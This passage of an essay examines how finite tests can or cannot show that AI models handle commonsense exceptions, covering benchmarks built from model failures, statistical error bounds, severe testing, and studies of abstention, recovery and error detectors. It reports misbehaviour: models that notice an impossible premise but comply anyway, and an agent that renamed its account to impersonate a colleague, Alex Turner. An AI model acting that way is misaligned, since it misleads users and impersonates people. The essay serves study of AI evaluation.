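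The 10 percent figure also leaves out a constant factor of 64. In Juba's proof, the upper limit on the failure rate is 64 times the number of combinations times the exception rate. That is 640 percent in this example, which rules out nothing. The proved limit would be below 10 percent only if exceptions were rarer than one in 64,000. The constant may be far larger than necessary, because Juba chose convenient values instead of the smallest possible ones.

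The opponent in this result is also much weaker than the breakdown company's customers, because it can choose potatoes as the exception but can't make them more common. The examples are still independent random draws from one distribution, and the guarantee covers future cases from that distribution.

### Tests built from failures

A tester can also deliberately collect questions that models get wrong. HellaSwag (2019), a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, used machine-generated wrong continuations, selected because other models had trouble recognizing them as wrong. People scored over 95 percent and the best models under 48 percent. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 95 percent. Adversarial NLI (2020) and Dynabench (2021) had people write questions for a live model until it made a mistake. These early collections are now mainly of historical interest,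 because they target the weaknesses of models that are long out of date.

In a much more recent example, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) created *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of questions that are easy for people. They looked at widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models and wrote new questions of similar kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

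They then made variants of each question by changing features such as names, word order or layout, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. Four people tried each original question without tools, and the researchers discarded questions that fewer than three people solved. After a further check for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, 136 families of four prompts remained, or 544 prompts.

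Kelly and colleagues gave each prompt to 18 models six times. On a single attempt, the top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time, while people were right on 90.8 percent of their attempts at the original questions in the final test. The stricter measure was the probability that a model would get a whole family right, with four attempts at each of its four prompts. It averaged 85.8 percent for the same five models, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest result, 92.4 percent.

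The gap between the two measures is partly arithmetic. If a model had an independent 97 percent chance on each attempt, it would get all 16 right only about 61 percent of the time. If it always got 97 percent of prompts right and always got the rest wrong, it would get all four prompts right about 89 percent of the time. The actual figure is much closer to 89 percent, so the leading models' errors mostly recur on the same prompts. That makes the errors more useful to an opponent, who can repeat a question the model has already got wrong.

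The results also make system g seem less far-fetched. Each of the top 12 models failed on only one of the four prompts in 61 to 85 percent of the families where it failed at all. It got the other three right on all six attempts, so a tester who had used only those three would have seen 18 correct answers out of 18. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. All 18 models together got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but made only 11 errors on the other three prompts combined. Variants were included in the test only if some model failed them, so such isolated failures are probably more common there than in ordinary use.

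In about 8 percent of wrong answers, a model made the kind of error we would expect from the qualification problem. Like an always-default system, it answered the familiar version of a question and missed the detail that made this one different, or it accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the writers had changed. But 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects that partly hide one another, which has little to do with exceptions to everyday rules.

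### Sixteen prompts on common sense

Only 16 of the 544 prompts, in four families, are about commonsense and physical reasoning. Even with a perfect score on them, the zero-error formula would put the upper limit on the error rate at 17 percent, at 95 percent confidence, if the 16 were independent. If the prompts within each family were either all answered correctly or all answered incorrectly, there would be only four independent items, and the limit would be 53 percent.

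The true limit is probably closer to 17 percent. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing others in the same family, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models. By the survey statisticians' formula, 16 prompts in families of four are equivalent to about 10 to 13 independent ones, which gives a limit of roughly 21 to 26 percent. This assumes that the commonsense families resemble the rest, and four families are too few to check that assumption.

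These are limits on how often a model errs on further prompts written and filtered in the same way, not on questions ordinary people ask about ordinary situations.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench tests common sense with questions that involve space and time, social situations and deliberately misleading wording. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *SimpleBench* that the test has 213 questions with six options each, and that a model's score is its average over five runs. The makers intended the questions to be easy for people and hard for the models of the time.

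OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 percent on SimpleBench, compared with 83.7 percent for people. In a later version of the leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was first with 76.4 percent. Models have since passed the human score. *SimpleBench* (2026), a record of the leaderboard on September 8, 2026, by the browser company Tabbit, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5 percent. The test's makers have crossed out the sentence on their home page that said people outperform every model.

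The human score comes from nine people who, according to Tabbit, each answered 25 random questions. Even if those 225 answers were independent, chance could have moved the score by about 5 percentage points in either direction. The models' lead of about 3 points is therefore too small to show that they are better than people at these questions, but people clearly no longer have a large advantage on this test.

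Claude Fable 5.1 got about 29 of the 213 questions wrong in an average run. It doesn't follow that the model gets 13 percent of everyday questions wrong. People missed slightly more of the 213, and it doesn't follow that they get that share of everyday questions wrong either.

### Why collected failures don't give a failure rate

One confirmed failure refutes a worst-case claim no matter how it was found, so no sampling distribution is needed. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra gave about 73 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts on Humanity's First Exam, so it does not always answer easy questions correctly.

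To estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, a tester would first need to know how many questions the writers discarded. Suppose a model errs on 2 percent of 321 selected questions and on none of the discarded ones. Its error rate on all the candidates is 1.6 percent if the writers started with 400, and 0.016 percent if they started with 40,000. Either rate would cover only questions that test writers think of, so the tester would also need to know how often users ask similar ones. Kelly and colleagues accept that their prompts are not "a uniform sample of everyday queries".

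Selecting questions because a model fails them can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A errs on one everyday question in 10,000 and model B on one in 100, and their errors are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the questions that A always gets wrong, A will score zero and B about 99 percent, although B errs 100 times as often in everyday use. Using several models as the filter reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. GPT-5.5 was one of the five models that Kelly and colleagues used to select questions, and it scored 84.5 percent on a single attempt. Some of the gap between that score and GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8 percent may come from the selection. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the questions were finished, so their own errors could not have affected the selection.

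The filter could also let in questions that models almost always get right. Models attempted each candidate question 20 times in all, and a single failure was enough for it to qualify. If each model had a 99 percent chance of answering correctly on every attempt, the question would still have had an 18 percent chance of qualifying. A later model might then do better on it through luck alone.

Past failures are more informative when a developer can sample them at random. Suppose an old model erred on 1 percent of last year's logged questions, and the developer draws 300 of those errors at random. If a new model gets all 300 right, it probably still fails on at most 1 percent of the old model's errors, or one in 10,000 of all the logged questions. An opponent with a list of the old model's mistakes would find that the new model repeats almost none of them. But the 300 items put no limit on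 new mistakes among the 99 percent of questions that the old model got right. An opponent needs to find only one such mistake, and the developer needs a separate random sample to estimate how common they are.

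## Added premises that let a finite test support more

A perfect score on random items bounds a model's average error but doesn't show how the model handles any particular exception the test omitted. To draw conclusions about untested exceptions, a tester has to add a premise about the world, the model, or how well the test would have exposed an error.

### Structure that settles untested cases

Suppose a boat sinks if and only if its load exceeds some limit, and a tester measures loads in whole kilograms. The boat floats with 400 kg and sinks with 401 kg. Those two trials determine the outcome for every load, because the boat must float with anything lighter and sink with anything heavier. A tester who knows only that the highest safe load is between 0 and 1,023 kg can find it in ten trials, since each trial near the midpoint halves the remaining range. The tester doesn't need a sampling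 distribution, and the result holds even if an opponent chooses the load.

The premise that only the total weight matters comes from what people know about floating. The two trials don't establish it, because a boat that also capsizes whenever 300 kg sits on one side could give the same results. McCarthy's critic would attack the premise by adding a leak or the wake of a passing ferry.

Structure can also tame combinations. With thirty yes-or-no conditions there are more than a billion possible cars. Suppose the tester somehow knows that every error the model makes has a trigger of at most two conditions, so that it errs, for example, whenever a car has both a potato in one tailpipe and a second tailpipe. Eight test cars are then enough. Each condition is absent from the first car and present in four of the other seven. There are 35 ways to choose four cars out of seven, so all thirty conditions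 can have different sets of four. For any two conditions:

1. The first car has neither.
2. Their sets are the same size but not identical, so some car has only one of the conditions and another has only the other.
3. Four plus four is more than seven, so at least one car has both.

Every possible trigger therefore occurs somewhere in the eight cars, and a model that is right about all eight is right about all billion. The argument about systems f and g still holds, because the premise excludes g, whose one error depends on all thirty conditions. But the guarantee fails if a model makes even one error that depends on three conditions. For example, a model might give the right answer when a car with a blocked tailpipe has a second one, but the wrong answer when the second is blocked too.

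Nobody knows of a comparable limit for common sense as a whole. Starting a car, borrowing a ladder and arriving late at a funeral have no single quantity in common, and nobody has found a maximum number of facts that can combine to change what happens. The premise also has to be true of the model's errors, which doesn't follow from its being true of the world. A boat has one load limit, but a model that answers correctly about 400 kg and 401 kg could still be wrong about 250 kg, because its answers don't have to follow a single threshold.

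### Evidence about how the model works

Studying the model's internal workings might supply part of the missing premise. Suppose researchers found that the model first determines whether exhaust gas can escape, and that its answers about exhausts depend on nothing else. Potatoes, packed snow and wasps' nests would then all affect the answer through one internal quantity. The tester would need to check that the answer follows from this quantity, which might take only a few items, and that the model gets the quantity right. The second check is still open-ended, because endlessly many things can block a pipe. The researchers' finding would also be based on a sample of inputs, and it might not hold for others.

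Some early evidence suggests that models contain internal signals that work across subjects. Earlier research had shown that a simple linear formula can predict from a model's internal activity whether a math question is answerable. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) examines whether such a signal carries over to other subjects and to conversations, using six open-weight models. A gate that used the signal to decide when the model should ask for clarification identified incomplete requests far more precisely than chance. Its success on the final task was close to that of a gate given the correct labels for which requests were incomplete. A signal's success in several subjects is a better reason to expect it to work in a new one than another thousand math questions would be. However, this signal detects missing information, and a description of a car with a potato in its tailpipe may have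 nothing missing.

In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich recommended causal models, arguing that they carry over to new situations better than correlations do, as long as the causal variables stay the same. A mechanic's knowledge of engines therefore carries over from a tailpipe blocked by a potato to one blocked by snow, but not to a car that won't start because it is installing a software update, which adds a new causal variable.

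### When a pass counts as evidence

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds in *Severe Testing* (2019) that a conjecture passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false, so agreement between the result and the conjecture is not enough. Mayo (2024) starts from a weaker principle, that we have no evidence for a claim C if "little if anything has been done that would ...".

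The same clean pass on 3,000 random items can be a severe test of one claim and almost no test of another.

| Claim | How it might be false | Chance that the test would have exposed this |
|---|---|---|
| The average error is below 0.1% | The average error is 0.1% or more | at least 95% |
| The model handles cars with one of two tailpipes blocked | It is always wrong about them, and they are one case in 10,000 | 26% |
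| The model is right about every case | It is wrong about one case with a probability of one in a million | 0.3% |

A very small set of questions that differ in a single condition can test some claims severely. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts an example that circulated online early that year, in which someone asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash a car. All four said to walk, although the car has to be there. *BrainBench* (2026) found an average accuracy of 40 percent on questions with this kind of unstated physical condition. It attributes the errors to models defaulting to the answer that is right in most similar-sounding situations.

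When the car wash is 50 meters away, a model that considers only the distance will say to walk, while one that considers the need to bring the car will say to drive. At 5 kilometers, both would say to drive, so a correct answer would be no evidence that the model had thought about the car. The tester can then add a second question at 50 meters that changes only the purpose of the trip, from washing the car to asking about opening hours. This changes the correct answer from "drive" to "walk", so a model that always gives the same answer fails one of the two questions.

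Such a pair is a severe test only of the condition that changes. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a prompting method that achieved 100 percent accuracy on the car wash question when the model's instructions were 10 lines long, but only 0 to 30 percent inside the 60-line instructions of a working product. A tester who varied the distance and the purpose but always used the short instructions would have missed this drop.

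A determined search for counterexamples can cover conditions that nobody wrote into a test plan. But a search by skilled people that finds nothing counts in the model's favor only if they would probably have found an error that was there. A developer could estimate this by training a copy of the model to be wrong about 20 odd situations and asking the searchers to find them. If they find all 20, they probably miss at most 14 percent of errors of that sort. If they then find none in the real model, the claim that it has no such errors has passed a fairly severe test. However, the calculation treats the 20 planted errors as a random sample of the errors that matter, and developers can plant only errors they have thought of.

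This standard is harder to apply to a broad claim, such as that a model has common sense, because the claim could be false in endlessly many ways. *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety* (Roberts, 2013) examined the problems that Mayo's approach faces with high-level theories. Mayo's answer, according to *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024), is that piecemeal tests of local claims can eventually make severe tests of higher-level theories possible. This seems right for an engine, because engineers know its parts and can test each one. For common sense, the tester would need a complete list of local claims, which the qualification problem rules out.

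### Whether induction needs local facts

Philosophers disagree about whether conclusions from samples always need facts about the subject. The philosopher of science John Norton thinks they do, and that no universal rule justifies inferring from some cases to others. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can reasonably conclude that all bismuth does, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally melt at the same temperature. The same inference about wax is poor, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton concludes that we reduce the risk of a wrong induction by learning more facts. A tester who follows him would take some of the budget for another 3,000 random items and spend it on finding out how the model handles exhausts.

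In *Reliable Reasoning*, Harman and Kulkarni (2007) use statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind PAC learning, and measure an inductive method's reliability by its expected percentage of errors. If the possible rules have a finite VC dimension, then with enough random examples from any distribution, the rule that fits them best will probably be almost as accurate as the best rule available. The proof uses no facts about particular subjects such as wax, bismuth or cars. The result therefore looks like a general justification of one important kind of induction.

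Norton's supporters can reply that the theorem still relies on a factual assumption, which is that the examples and the future cases are independent draws from one distribution. No theorem can establish that. Harman and Kulkarni's supporters can answer that this assumption is much weaker than a theory of engines and is the same in every subject. That is a good answer for average error. In *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, Thagard (2009) accepted that statistical learning theory is highly relevant to induction, but disputed some of the conclusions Harman and Kulkarni drew from it and proposed a broader procedure for assessing inductive methods. A tester who worries more about carbon monoxide than about stranded drivers has a practical reason to want a broader assessment than a percentage of errors.

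One difficulty for Norton's view is that the facts it relies on need inductive support themselves. People learned by induction, for example, that samples of an element melt at the same temperature. Norton argues that this problem is less troubling than the one universal rules face, because the simple arguments against those rules don't create comparable difficulties for local facts. *The Facts of the Matter*, a reply to Norton published online by Cambridge University Press in 2022, objects that the main disputes about induction concern its proper standards and aims, which facts can't settle. Two testers could agree on all the facts about a model and its users and still disagree about whether a low average error is good enough.

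Each side is right about a different claim. A tester who wants to bound the average error needs facts about where the cases come from but none about cars. To draw a conclusion about one untested exception, the tester needs facts about cars, the model, or both. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly specifies conditions that must hold before benchmark scores can support broader scientific conclusions.

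### People do not foresee every exception either

It may seem unfair to demand that a model be ready for every exception, since no driver is. Drivers turn the key without checking the tailpipe, and if nothing happens, they look for the reason or call for help. A tester could therefore measure whether a model detects that something is wrong and recovers, without testing whether it predicted the cause.

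Dietterich made a similar argument in 2017. He used the potato in the tailpipe to show that nobody can model everything, and concluded that every AI system must act on an incomplete model of the world. The causes missing from that model are its "unknown unknowns". He quoted a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that almost any error will paralyze a typical program, while a person whose first attempt fails will find another way.

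Dietterich's examples show how difficult it was for the systems of the time to detect unfamiliar inputs. His group had trained a program to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 groups. It had to choose one of the 54, so it misclassified every leaf, twig and unfamiliar bug. When the group let it reject photographs it classified with low confidence, it still accepted 20 percent of the unfamiliar objects and rejected 20 percent of the familiar insects. In another experiment, a program trained only on the letters A and B had to recognize other letters as new. To miss fewer than 5 percent of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

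People also fail to notice some unanswerable questions. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) asked people whether questions were answerable, drawing on 24 math and commonsense questions, half of them unanswerable. The 83 people in the final analysis recognized unanswerable questions more often than chance but did better on answerable ones, mainly because of the math questions. Seven reasoning models were worse than people at declining to answer, even when warned that information might be missing. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the result is better evidence about people than about the best AI systems.

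### Whether models notice and stop

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions and found that additional training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24 percent on average. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), the questions are unanswerable for six reasons, including false premises and outdated facts, but in 13 parts of the benchmark the reason is that the context omits something the question depends on.

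Noticing that information is missing is different from noticing that information is wrong. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added an unsupported statement to math problems that couldn't be answered without more information. Some statements were useless (Jones was born in Ohio), while others supplied a number (Jones sells each item for $3). When the statement supplied a number, four small and medium-sized models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to point out that the problem was unanswerable. Madiraju accepts that this can be reasonable, since people normally go along with what a questioner tells them, but the behavior matters more when the statement comes from a faulty database. A test made only of questions with missing facts would not have revealed the difference.

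Even when a model notices a problem, it may carry on. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 requests that assume something impossible, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 meters underwater, and that include numbers inviting a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, refused to go along with 54.8 percent of the requests, noticed the problem but complied in 13.5 percent, and never mentioned it in 31.1 percent. GLM-5.1 refused 27.1 percent and noticed but complied in 44 percent. Wu and colleagues then took the requests where four of the models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked about the underlying facts without the surrounding task. The models answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time, so testing whether they knew these facts would have been a poor test of whether they used them.

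These percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests to make models fail. A different selection can give very different results. Claude Opus 4.6 refused only 44.5 percent of Wu and colleagues' requests. Arena, a website that ranks AI models, published a test of 100 nonsensical questions with realistic technical terms. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same series as Opus 4.6, clearly objected to 91 percent of them, and the lowest score on that test was 2 percent. All these models are older than the current leaders, but a newer model's detection rate will also depend on which problems the testers choose.

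### Whether models recover

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested recovery directly. They gave nine models 400 tasks that required software tools and made some tools fail. Some failures produced an error message. Others were silent, so the tool returned an answer in the right format that made no sense, such as a negative number of items in stock. A model recovered if it tried again, found another route, or gave up on a task that had become impossible. These are the average recovery rates when the instructions warned that tools might fail:

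| Type of failure | With an error message | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, so trying again works | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

The warning helped every model, but silent failures remained much harder than failures that return an error message. A silent failure is like a fuel gauge stuck on "full", because the driver has to doubt something that looks normal.

Agents often have the evidence they need and don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to analyze 95 failed runs of teams of agents. In 72 percent of them, something contradicted the agents' mistake before the run failed, and in 88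 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. Evidence of a mistake is therefore often available, and better detection could prevent many failures. The figures don't measure how often agents recover, since a run in which they recovered fully would probably not have failed.

### Testing the detector

Testing whether a system detects exceptions, instead of whether it foresees them, raises the original problem again, because a tester can try a detector only on a sample of exceptions. Dietterich (2017) presented a project that aimed for PAC guarantees for detecting unknown unknowns, but a PAC guarantee also depends on a distribution.

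*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tests such a guarantee on real questions from an internet forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. The aim was to certify that a model would answer no more than 15 percent of the questions with false assumptions. Four of five models met this target, but they could still answer only 9 to 25 percent of questions. The fifth answered 8 of the 77 false-assumption questions in the certification sample, which put the upper bound on its rate at 18 percent. On a separate test sample, its rate was only 6.6 percent. When the researchers divided the data differently, they could issue a certificate only about half the time.

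Even an imperfect detector can reduce the risk, because

P(undetected error) = P(error) × P(detector misses it, given an error).

If the model errs on at most 0.1 percent of cases and the detector misses at most 10 percent of those errors, undetected errors make up at most 0.01 percent of cases. Showing this directly would take about 30,000 items answered without a mistake. But if the model has passed 3,000 items without a mistake, the tester has no real errors to try the detector on. The tester has to invent some, and the detector may do better on those than on real ones. If the model's only real error concerns second tailpipes, and the detector is another copy of the model, the detector will probably miss that error every time.

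A second detector could check what the first one lets through, and a third could check the second. If each catches 90 percent of the errors that reach it, the rate of undetected errors falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, then to one in 100,000. Some errors can still get through however many detectors are added, but this matters little if only the average error rate needs to be low enough. If 1 percent of errors escape every detector for the same reason, though, adding detectors cannot reduce the rate below one in 100,000. Nor can adding detectors support a worst-case claim, because an opponent needs only one error that gets past them all.

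Checking the outcome avoids part of this problem. A driver who turns the key and hears nothing knows that something is wrong, whether the cause is a potato, a hawk or something nobody has thought of, because anything that keeps the engine from starting produces the same silence. A system that checks outcomes can therefore respond to exceptions that are missing from both its knowledge and its tests, provided the failure is visible and there is still time to recover. Neither condition holds for someone who follows a model's advice to start a car in a closed garage, because the engine starts normally and carbon monoxide has no smell.
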